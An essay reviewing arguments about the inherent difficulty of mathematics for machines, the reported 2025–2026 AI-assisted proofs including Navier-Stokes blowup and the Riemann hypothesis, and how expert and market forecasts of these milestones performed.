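In their Silicon Reckoner summary, Dean and Naibo wrote that, as far as they knew, automated methods had not resolved any significant open question of the "every n" form or above. This didn't surprise them, because brute force alone can't confirm such a statement.

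The difficulty with this explanation is that a program can search through proofs instead of numbers. "The Riemann hypothesis has a proof" is a statement of the simplest form, one about the existence of something a computer can check. The claim that a theorem has a proof always has this form, whatever the logical form of the theorem. Mathematicians, too, prove that every number has a property without testing each one.

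Dean and Naibo concede this, but they expect the search for such proofs to be hard in practice, partly because of induction. To prove by induction that every number has a property, one shows that 1 has it and that if any number has it, so does the next. Often this works only for a stronger claim than the original. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square, as in 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Knowing only that the sum so far is some square isn't enough, because adding the next odd number to an arbitrary square needn't give another square. Induction works if one guesses that the sum is exactly n², since adding the next odd number gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².

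No general method can determine in advance how complicated the stronger claim has to be. Dean and Naibo conclude that automated provers seem "no better off than human mathematicians" in this respect. That is a good reason to doubt that machines will find such proofs effortlessly, but not to expect them to be slower than people. Dean and Naibo add that provers lacked the human ability to find the right claim without brute force, but that was an observation about the programs of 2024 and doesn't follow from any theorem.

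### Hard in general, easier in particular

The questions mathematicians choose may be easier than arbitrary ones, as Dean and Naibo illustrate with prime numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1. The obvious way to test whether a number is prime is to try dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. Numbers of this form have a much faster test when p is an odd prime. It uses a sequence that starts with 4, where each later number is the square of the previous one minus 2. 2ᵖ − 1 is prime exactly if it divides the (p − 1)th number in the sequence. For p = 5, the sequence is 4, 14, 194, 37,634, and the last number is 31 × 1,214, so 31 is prime. In 1876, Édouard Lucas showed by hand calculation that the 39-digit number 2¹²⁷ − 1 is prime. Trial division would have taken up to about 10¹⁹ steps.

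The statements that mathematicians choose could be a special case of this kind, because mathematicians tend to pick questions that connect with existing theory, which supplies tools for answering them. Famous open problems could also be harder than most, since the existing tools have failed on them. Dean and Naibo call for a theory of how difficult "naturally occurring" questions are, and note that Rabin had seen the need for one in 1974. Without such a theory, no theorem justifies inferring that the Riemann hypothesis is hard to settle from the difficulty of the general problem.

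Chess is hard in general, but machines play it well in practice. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ganesalingam and gowers on automated theorem proving* pointed out that chess generalized to boards of any size is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Yet programs play ordinary chess far better than any person, because good rules of thumb exist for the positions that come up. Another comment was that nobody had such rules for theorem proving in general. That was a fair reply at the time, but it only described what programmers had found so far.

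Good judgment about which steps are promising lets a search reach much longer proofs. Suppose that a computer can try a trillion sequences of steps. With two equally promising options at each step, it can cover every proof of up to about 40 steps. If it can judge the options well enough to cut their effective number to 1.1 per step, the same number of tries can reach proofs of about 290 steps. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, as the theorems require. But better judgment helps here much more than a faster chip, so Lighthill's observation about computer power doesn't settle what a better-trained system can do.

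The theorems also apply to people, unless people can do something that no computer can, and Dean and Naibo don't rely on any such difference. Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem despite these limits, and the theorems don't rule out a machine doing comparable work in a week. A logician who commented on the Silicon Reckoner post agreed that inherent complexity limits AI, but couldn't see why machines wouldn't find proofs substantially faster than people within those limits. This objection stands because the theorems don't give a value of λ for people or machines.

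### Which claims survived 2026?

The theorems still hold, but Dean and Naibo's predictions about practice have held up less well. In 2024 they allowed that automated methods might one day resolve a high-profile problem by something like brute force, but thought that "it may still be a long way off". In the Silicon Reckoner summary, they wrote that nothing in principle ruled out a headline announcing such a result in tomorrow's newspaper. The first headline about a Millennium Prize Problem came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. OpenAI had written out its results in full in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

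A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has the "every n" form that they had thought beyond the reach of automated methods, followed in November. So did a proof that the permanent is much harder to compute than the determinant, which has the "for every n there is an m" form. It means that for every power k, there is a table size n at which computing the permanent takes more than nᵏ steps, and a computer could in principle check this for any given k and n. The logical form of a statement therefore didn't mark the limit of what machines could help prove.

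Brute force also doesn't describe the proof of the Riemann hypothesis well. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that the proof took months of expert-guided work and draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Dean and Naibo had described this use of ideas from apparently unrelated subjects as characteristic of how people, but not machines, solve famous problems.

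Like their examples, the proof is too long for anyone to read through. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But the technology outlet 新智元 reports in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) that the exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes, about 3,000 times smaller than the proof about Pythagorean triples. One independent checking program accepted all of it in under 28 minutes. The theorems are about infeasibility, and the proof's length didn't make it infeasible to find or check.

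Dean and Naibo had already narrowed one claim before these results. In the abstract of their 2024 version, they described the methods in their examples as "capable of deciding only statements of low logical complexity". They left this out of the abstract of the version published in Philosophia Mathematica, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2025), and concluded only that the results "obtained thus far" don't count against the inherent difficulty of finding proofs. The narrower claim was much easier to defend, but it gave no reason to expect the next results to be similar.

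### What can a defender still say?

A mathematician guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so a defender can fairly object to calling that proof "automated". But Torres also cites Quanta's report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Moreover, Dean and Naibo concluded that AI would not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs, which would be false even if AI only helped people find them.

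Another possibility is that the famous problems AI systems have solved happened to be easy for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought this a reasonable suspicion until November. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that it no longer was, because the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Naming a problem in advance rules out picking an easy one afterwards, but it doesn't show that the same methods would work as well on the remaining problems, and P versus NP is still unsolved.

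The claim that settling open questions will always be difficult is easiest to defend in a general form, but in that form it doesn't support a prediction of slow AI progress. No machine will ever decide every mathematical statement, and people and machines can always pose harder problems than the ones they have solved. Both of these facts would still hold if AI settled a hundred famous problems a year.

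Some open problems may be impossible to prove or refute from the usual axioms. P versus NP could be one of them, and then neither people nor machines could settle it without new axioms. Before November, the same was possible for the Riemann hypothesis, but a proof that the axioms couldn't settle it would have shown that it was true, because if it were false, some number would break Lagarias's rule and a computer could verify that. P ≠ NP has a more complicated form, so no single number could refute it, and a proof that the axioms can't settle it wouldn't by itself show whether it is true.

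## What happened when AI systems were set on famous problems?

Premise B is that whatever is slow for mathematicians will be slow for AI. Until 2025 there was little evidence either way, because AI systems had settled few open problems that mathematicians cared about. In July 2025 the best systems were solving contest problems for school students, and sixteen months later one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

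How much each result counts against B depends partly on how much help the AI had. Some systems worked from a single prompt, while others had a specialist steering them for weeks. It also depends on whether the proof was new, because an AI system can "solve" an open problem by finding a published solution that mathematicians had overlooked.

### From contest problems to research questions

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI system had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each system scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. The systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. The Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's. The problem setters already had solutions, so the scores did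 not show how the systems would do on unsolved problems.

Many of the first AI attempts at research problems used questions posed by Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than a thousand of them on his website. In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the unsolved ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers, which was useful but produced no new proofs.

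A better case came in January 2026 with problem 728 on Bloom's list, a 1975 question about when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 produced an argument, and Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, turned it into a proof verified in Lean. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at UCLA, judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. However, people had worked out what Erdős must have meant and given feedback on a first attempt. They also found similar results by similar methods in the literature, but no earlier solution to this problem.

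In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran an experiment called First Proof, designed to keep AI systems from finding the answers in the literature. They posted ten questions from their own research, which they had answered but not published, and released their encrypted answers a week later. OpenAI at first thought six of its answers were right, then withdrew one. Its staff had picked the best of several attempts and asked the model to expand some of them, so the work was only partly autonomous. The questions were fairly small, with proofs of about five pages.

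In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946, the first well-known conjecture to be settled by an AI system. It concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a carefully scaled square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that for every ε above 0, no arrangement has more than n^(1+ε) such pairs once n is large enough. The disproof shows that for some fixed ε above 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed this limit.

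Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Gowers as saying that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he thought no person should get credit for the solution itself. The proof was new but used existing tools, as most proofs by people do. OpenAI released ten more results on 1 August.

### Navier-Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. The prize problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning roughly that its velocity grows without limit within a finite time. The official problem statement also accepts a blowup in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the question had been open for roughly 90 years. On 8 September 2026, the company released a proof that blowup can happen.

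*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how the work began. On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumors that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems, so they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agent started. Writing and verifying the Lean version took another 17 hours with a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

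Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, but the total shows that elapsed time is a poor measure of the effort. Six Millennium problems were open when OpenAI started, and it announced a solution to only one.

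During those 88 hours, OpenAI's researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). One of the researchers, Dan Roberts, compared the job to a bumblebee's cross-pollination. The model wrote the pages of mathematics, but people influenced which ideas were brought together.

### Whose idea was the blowup?

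Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a promising way to construct blowups, which Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*. The method starts with a smooth flow and adds a small correction that oscillates much faster in space. The slower part of the flow amplifies this correction exponentially, until the correction dominates shortly before the blowup time. The next correction oscillates faster still, and the process repeats. If each correction to the flow is fairly large while the extra force it requires is tiny, then after infinitely many steps the flow blows up and the total force stays smooth.

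The difficulty was keeping the force smooth. Tao (2026) noted on Mastodon that, for several equations related to Navier-Stokes, the method had produced blowups only with a rougher force. With substantial AI help, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, found a variant that kept the force smooth. It worked for several equations, including the three-dimensional Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Tao wrote on 7 September that their method very probably extended to Navier-Stokes. OpenAI's agents already had a proof, which the company announced the next day.

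The two mathematicians had worked on the project for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and made their breakthrough on 15 August. In Willison's summary, they then heard that people at OpenAI were attacking a related problem in much the same way, and Buckmaster asked when OpenAI's team had sent its first prompt. OpenAI eventually agreed that it had done so only in the past few days, after information about their work had reached the company. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions containing all their drafts. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

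OpenAI offered to wait until Buckmaster had published, or to let him write a paper about its result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a coauthor because he worked for a competitor. The company publicly acknowledged that it had focused on Navier-Stokes after hearing about similar research, but said that it "did not see any of their work through any means". Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

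The dispute matters much more for credit than for premise B. Even if OpenAI's model never saw a draft, the rumor was a hint, since anyone who believed it also believed that a proof was within reach. So the 88 hours don't measure how long the problem would have taken without any hint. But even if we count from the start of Alpöge and Buckmaster's project and assume that the model benefited from everything they wrote, the problem was solved after about a year of work, with AI doing a large share, and three weeks after their breakthrough.

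OpenAI's result came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written argument. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem, but readers have to check the written proof separately.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup for the Navier-Stokes equations with no outside force. They again used AI heavily and included a Lean version. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says specialists expected the Navier-Stokes strategy. In this strategy, a computer finds an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and rigorous estimates then show that an exact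 solution lies nearby.

### The release of 6 October

On 6 October, OpenAI published several hundred results at once, most of them from a single prompt. Quanta reports 377 results. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counts 372 results across 719 documents, and Buzzard counts 722 papers. On either count of results, this is by far the largest body of nearly autonomous work in the record.

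The checking was uneven. Buzzard reports on Xena that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. Of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard found about 38 for which the code doesn't state the main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise. By mid-November nobody had systematically run the full set of tests on the rest, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

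Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, objected that the papers don't attribute ideas properly and contain errors serious enough for retraction. When a paper doesn't explain which steps are new and which are well known, outsiders can't easily tell how much the model found and how much it assembled from existing work.

The bylines don't help either. Quanta points out in *Transformation* that OpenAI has published its mathematics under the company's name alone since its May result. Anthropic, by contrast, has listed Claude as an author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, calling on authors to disclose their use of AI and to reserve credit and responsibility for people.

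### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, a number theorist, had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis eventually. On 20 November he posted a four-page note and the Lean code for a proof, but no paper. The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that control how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that mathematicians often use "generalized" for a wider family of functions, which the proof doesn't cover.

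AI had already made progress on the problem that autumn. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) mentions a proof that every non-trivial zero lies within 3/8 of the critical line, so its real part is at most 7/8. The error in the predicted number of primes below x is then at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴ that is 10²¹, compared with 10¹² if all the zeros are on the line. Aaronson thought this weaker result already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

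The new proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler setting, curves over finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements). In simplified form, the method bounds the number of points on a curve, N, using a polynomial that equals 0 at every point. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so N is at most D. If each point is a zero of multiplicity m, as x = 3 is a zero of multiplicity 2 for (x − 3)², then N is at most D/m. A large m makes this bound sharp enough to prove the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for these curves.

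Multiplicity is hard to imitate for whole numbers. We can detect a double zero of a polynomial by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different group of symmetries, and each lift stands in for some multiplicity. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, so a sum up to one million needs about a thousand.

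Alpöge's note includes a timeline that Claude compiled:

- On 6 October, OpenAI's release included an argument that Alpöge recognized as Stepanov's method without multiplicity.
- On 9 October, he and Claude were studying elliptic curves with extra symmetry, on which the high derivatives of a certain function are divisible by high powers of a prime.
- From 19 October, they worked on a new argument over finite fields and looked for automorphic forms that could do the same job for whole numbers.
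- On 20 October, they settled on a sum that runs over primes and their powers.
- On 16 November, they had the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

The first and last entries are 41 days apart. Quanta describes months of guided work, which presumably includes what the two had done together before October.

### Who contributed which idea?

Alpöge chose the direction. By his own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, he was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a toy problem, and he guided Claude to the right analogous situation. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. He has little mastery of automorphic forms on the larger groups the proof requires, so Claude did most of the technical work there.

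Maier writes that the note credits Claude with the decisive idea of using a chain of theta lifts. But in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the toy problem led "us" to consider chains, which suggests that this step was joint work, and Claude suggested that the chain should have length √X. The length is the surprising part, since few people would think of applying an operation a thousand times to study the primes up to a million.

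OpenAI's model also deserves some credit for the first step, as do the number theorists whose theorems the proof uses. The credit therefore can't be divided neatly between humans and AI, even in this case, the most heavily guided one in the record.

Most of this account comes only from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, and specialists haven't been able to check it. One told Quanta that the outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Quanta nevertheless wrote that this result, unlike other recent ones, had needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

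In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI, and suspects this is due to both skill and access to better models. He first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in a vast library and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, he agreed the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive and admitted he didn't know how to judge the achievement. A fair test would be to give the same model to other number theorists, or to let it work on the problem unaided for 41 days.

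The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Masullo considers it far from ready, according to Mowshowitz.

### Checking the proof

A false proof could get past Lean if the code misstated the hypothesis, changed a definition, or exploited a bug in Lean. Lean had such a bug in 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked each possibility and announced on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

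Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, a plain record of every logical step. Two separate tools compared its final theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several programs, some written independently in other programming languages, then checked the export. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if set theory is sound. The checkers read only the export, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them.

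Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check with Claude Code. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran another set of checks, put the chance that anything was "fishy" at approximately zero.

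Some of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein's checks of this version finished on 26 November, and all six checking programs accepted it.

Machine checking also has a good track record on AI proofs so far. When Aaronson wrote about the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, though several without a certificate had.

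Before the Riemann proof, Anthropic had used AI to write a known proof of Fermat's last theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and could confirm that it compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The work was demanding, but it didn't solve an open problem, because Wiles had proved the theorem three decades earlier.

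### Two problems in optimization

On 24 November, four days after the Riemann announcement, OpenAI released solutions to two problems about linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity, such as profit, under constraints such as limited labor and materials. The quantity and the constraints must be linear, so doubling an input doubles its effect.

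Efficient algorithms for this have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they need can grow with the number of digits in the data. A problem with constraints like "at most 3.14159265" could take more steps than the same problem with "at most 3". OpenAI's new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means that the limit on its number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

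The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The constraints of a linear program enclose a region with flat faces, like a cut gem in many dimensions, and an optimal solution, if there is one, can usually be found at a corner. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a short path along the edges joins any two corners, and he proposed an exact limit on its length. Francisco Santos refuted that limit in 2010, but a weaker version, with a limit that is some fixed power of the numbers of faces and dimensions, remained open. OpenAI's proof that this version is also false passed verification in Lean.

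The classic simplex method solves linear programs by walking from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region. If some regions have corners connected only by very long paths, no method of this kind can be fast from every starting corner. A strongly polynomial algorithm therefore has to do something other than walk along the edges of the given region.

### The results side by side

| Result | Years open | AI system | What people supplied | Time | Check |
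|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Already solved | OpenAI and DeepMind models | The contest problems | 9 hours | Human graders |
| Erdős problem 728, January 2026 | About 50 | GPT-5.2 and Aristotle | Intended meaning, feedback | Unclear | Lean |
| First Proof, February 2026 | Solved but unpublished | Several | For OpenAI, choice among attempts | One week | Experts |
| Unit distances, May 2026 | 80 | OpenAI model | Existing theorems | Unclear | Mathematicians |
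| Navier-Stokes, September 2026 | About 90 | 10,000 OpenAI agents | An earlier strategy, ideas passed between teams | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | Lean |
| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | Varied | OpenAI models | Mostly a single prompt | Unclear | Lean code for about 45% of papers |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 167 | Claude | Direction, toy problem, choice of setting | 41 days | Lean and several independent checkers |
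| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture, November 2026 | 69 since Hirsch's original | OpenAI model | Unclear | Unclear | Lean |

The times aren't directly comparable, because one mathematician talking to Claude for 41 days is a very different effort from 10,000 agents running for 88 hours. They also don't include the years of training and earlier mathematics behind each result. Still, the known times are all far shorter than the decades that premise B would lead us to expect.

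Four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems remained open in early December 2026. They are P versus NP, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture about rational solutions of certain cubic equations, the Hodge conjecture about which geometric features of a space come from polynomial equations, and the Yang-Mills problem of constructing a rigorous version of the quantum theory behind the nuclear forces.

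Proofs of some of these problems would be harder to check than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already added the statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib and vetted it. For example, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. According to Buzzard, Mathlib doesn't yet have everything the statement needs, so people would have to read those definitions carefully before they could trust a machine-checked proof.

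## How well did forecasts of machine mathematics do?

Premise 2.2 of the argument is that experts' expectations are a reliable guide to how long a problem will take. Gasarch's polls can't test this properly while P versus NP is open, but forecasts about AI can, because AI systems have now reached several milestones whose dates people had tried to predict.

### From ten years to a century

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They had some evidence, since their program Logic Theorist had already proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. But those theorems were old and elementary, and by 1968 neither prediction had come true. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.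 The theorem prediction came true 28 years late if the Robbins problem, which the program EQP solved in 1996, counts as important, and 58 years late if no computer result counts as important before the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026.

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes Gowers's forecast from 2000 that computers would first take over routine work, leaving mathematicians free for deeper ideas. He expected this golden age to be short, because "during the next century" computers would become good enough at proving theorems to transform pure mathematics completely. A team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote in April 2026 that the golden age was just beginning, and seven months later an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Gowers seems to have got the order of events right, but his forecast was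 much easier to get right than Simon and Newell's, because a breakthrough in any year up to about 2100 would have fitted it.

AI researchers also expected a long wait. In 2016 Katja Grace and several colleagues surveyed 352 of them, and asked some when AI would routinely come up with and prove, without help, theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. The median answer was around 2060. OpenAI's release of October 2026 doesn't clearly meet this milestone, because its models mostly solved problems that people had posed, which is easier than coming up with the theorems as well. But it came much closer than most of the respondents expected for 2026.

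### What mathematicians expected in the 2020s

Tao's forecasts have ranged from nearly exact to badly wrong. In 2023 he predicted that AI could be a reliable coauthor in mathematical research by 2026, which The Decoder counts as correct. In October 2026 he estimated that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The proof came about a month later. He correctly expected a collaboration, but his date was about 24 years too late. The 2023 forecast was about tools that were visibly improving, so it was closer to what Armstrong and Sotala call grind, whereas the Riemann forecast depended on an idea that nobody had published.

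In interviews from about the end of 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked Tao, Gowers, the Fields medalist Richard Borcherds and the Olympiad specialist Evan Chen when AI might automate mathematical research. All four thought it possible in principle. Borcherds reasoned that AI wouldn't overtake people within a year but almost certainly would within a hundred, and settled on "about ten years or so". Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years, but agreed that full automation might be possible within a decade if somebody funded a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

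Neither forecast period is over. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, which makes Tao's forecast of three to four years look too cautious, though writing proofs on request is only part of research. Hvylya's *Human AI hybrids will dominate math far longer than people think* reports that in spring 2026 Tao still expected teams of people and AI to dominate mathematics "for a lot longer". The October release doesn't fit that view, although the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does.

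In March 2025, Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be writing papers as good as the best of 2025. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. The AI system has to produce number theory papers at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, with no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge. He offered odds of 3 to 1, so he would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding.

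Epoch AI interviewed Litt too, apparently around the end of 2025, and he still thought 25% was about right, or perhaps a little low. He gave about a 15% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within ten years. He expected at most one of the Millennium Prize Problems to be solved in that time, and none by an AI system working autonomously.

He changed his mind about the bet soon afterwards. In a statement that Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduced in February, he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." He also told Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that AI systems had done better on the First Proof questions than he expected. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had already put his chance of losing at 56% in December 2025, and at 63% by April 2026.

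Litt's reasoning about the Riemann hypothesis was more accurate than his predicted date. He thought a proof should look like André Weil's proof of the analogous statement for curves over finite fields, with some steps reworked for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude started from that analogy, but they adapted Stepanov's proof instead of Weil's. According to Litt, when Weil found his proof in the 1940s, people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself to follow soon, but it took about eighty more years.

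Some of the most accurate forecasts came from people with a commercial interest in predicting early dates. *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem* contains the transcript of a podcast recorded before any AI system had won Olympiad gold, in which Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, the founders of Harmonic, guessed when AI would reach several milestones. They expected to win the Olympiad in 2024 or 2025, and thought an "easy" Millennium problem (transcribed as "Not via Stokes", almost certainly Navier-Stokes) might be solved in 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in 2029. They were right about the year of the first Millennium problem, but their date for the Riemann hypothesis was three years too late. Simon and Newell were also building the technology they made predictions about, and their predictions were decades too early, so we can't simply trust forecasts from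 builders.

### What forecasting sites showed

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast an event, and for questions about dates it displays the median forecast. In November 2025 it had two questions that covered the Riemann hypothesis. One asked about all six open Millennium problems and appears beside *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). The other asked only about the Riemann hypothesis and appears beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). The later medians below come from Mowshowitz, and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives the same figure for the last of them.

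| Date of snapshot | Median date for the Riemann hypothesis | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, question on six problems | December 2059 | 21 |
| November 2025, separate question | April 2044 | 65 |
| July 2026 | 2040s | Unclear |
| Mid-November 2026 | 2035 | Unclear |

The two medians from November 2025 differ by more than 15 years, although both are for the same event on the same site. Few people answered, and the two groups were different. With 21 forecasts, the median is roughly the eleventh-earliest date, so a few new forecasters can move it by years.

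An even smaller group answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which asks when AI will settle a Millennium problem. The median forecast was October 2039 in about November 2024 and December 2033 two months later, when there were 14 forecasters. It was July 2036 in July 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026, when there were 17 forecasters. The forecast probability that AI would settle a Millennium problem before 2030 fell from 39% in January 2025 to 26.5% in June 2026. AI systems won Olympiad gold and disproved the unit distance conjecture during those 17 months, so the fall probably reflects a change in who was forecasting.

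Many forecasters also enter a number once and never update it. Mowshowitz therefore thinks the real expectation just before the Riemann proof was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

A median of 2035 for the question about an AI system "operating independently" doesn't mean that people expected every Millennium problem to stay open until then. People helped with both the Navier-Stokes proof and the Riemann proof, so it isn't clear that either would count. The question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal, and journals can take a year or more to review a long paper. Someone who predicted the exact day of the Navier-Stokes proof could therefore have entered a date in 2028 and been right.

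Manifold's market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* similarly requires a proof in a prestigious journal. In October 2025, its traders gave an 86% chance to no proof, 8% to a collaboration between people and AI, and 3% to AI alone. By February 2026, they gave 75% to no proof and 20% to a collaboration. The traders were right about the most likely route, and their forecasts moved in the right direction months before most of the evidence arrived. But the market was tiny, so its prices reflect the views of only a few people.

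### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, a common way to score probability forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Three more forecasts are precise enough to score. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 people forecast whether that would happen before July 2025. In Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, traders bet on whether one particular company would find the proof. In Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, 63 forecasters predicted whether a proof would show the hypothesis to be true or false, if one came by 2100.

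| Forecast | Chance given | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| OpenAI is first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, before 2027 (given in April 2026) | 3% | No | 0.0009 |
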